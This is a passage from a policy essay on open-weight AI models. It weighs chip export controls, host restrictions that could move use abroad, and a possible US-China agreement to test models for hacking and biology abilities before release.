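If each Moonshot release matches a closed model from five months earlier, Moonshot's latest model trails the best closed model by an average of 8 months when the company publishes every six months and 11 months when it publishes once a year. The slower schedule would therefore give defenders about three more months on average. They would gain more if the chip shortage also made each new model weaker, and less if Zhipu or DeepSeek published a comparable model in between.

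Chip controls slow every project that needs the chips, whether it is building a hacking model or a translation model. They also do not restrict American and European releases. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that such controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, and the government still has to make use of the extra time.

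A chip shortage may even encourage open release. If Webster is right that Chinese companies publish weights partly because they can't serve all their customers, tighter chip controls would give them another reason to let others run the models on their own hardware. The result could be fewer new Chinese models, but a larger share of them free to download.

### Moving use abroad, or agreeing on limits

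*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also argues against restriction because it moves the use of open models to places with less oversight. If the United States banned American hosts from selling Kimi, customers in Brazil or Indonesia could go to hosts elsewhere. American police would then find it harder to get those hosts' records or make them close an account.

This is a real drawback only if American hosts provide useful oversight. RUSI found no sign of compulsory screening at the prominent hosts it reviewed, so for now moving abroad might make little difference. The argument would be much stronger if the law required American hosts to screen requests and keep records, because a ban would then drive customers away from hosts that monitor for misuse. It therefore supports regulating hosts more than it supports leaving them alone.

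It also applies less to American businesses than to criminals. Airbnb is unlikely to send its customers' messages to an obscure foreign host to get round a ban. It would probably switch to an American or French model and pay more if necessary.

An international agreement could avoid some of this displacement. The United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Open weights were not prominent on the agenda. As the two presidents met that month, Hedlin observed that what to do about open weights had received surprisingly little attention.

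Just Security suggests inviting China to help build a neutral international agency that would test Chinese and American models. Beijing and Washington might both resist letting foreigners examine an unreleased model. They could start with something smaller, such as agreeing on a set of hacking and biology tests, running them domestically and delaying the release of any model that failed.

Such an agreement would be unusually easy to check in one respect, because a state can't secretly publish a model to the world, even if it can train one in secret. Foreign testers could examine any released model within days. The other government would learn of a violation too late to undo it, but could respond by withholding further cooperation. Agreeing on which abilities are too dangerous would be harder, since each government would suspect the other of choosing tests that favoured its own companies.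 A deal between the two governments also wouldn't cover the French company Mistral.
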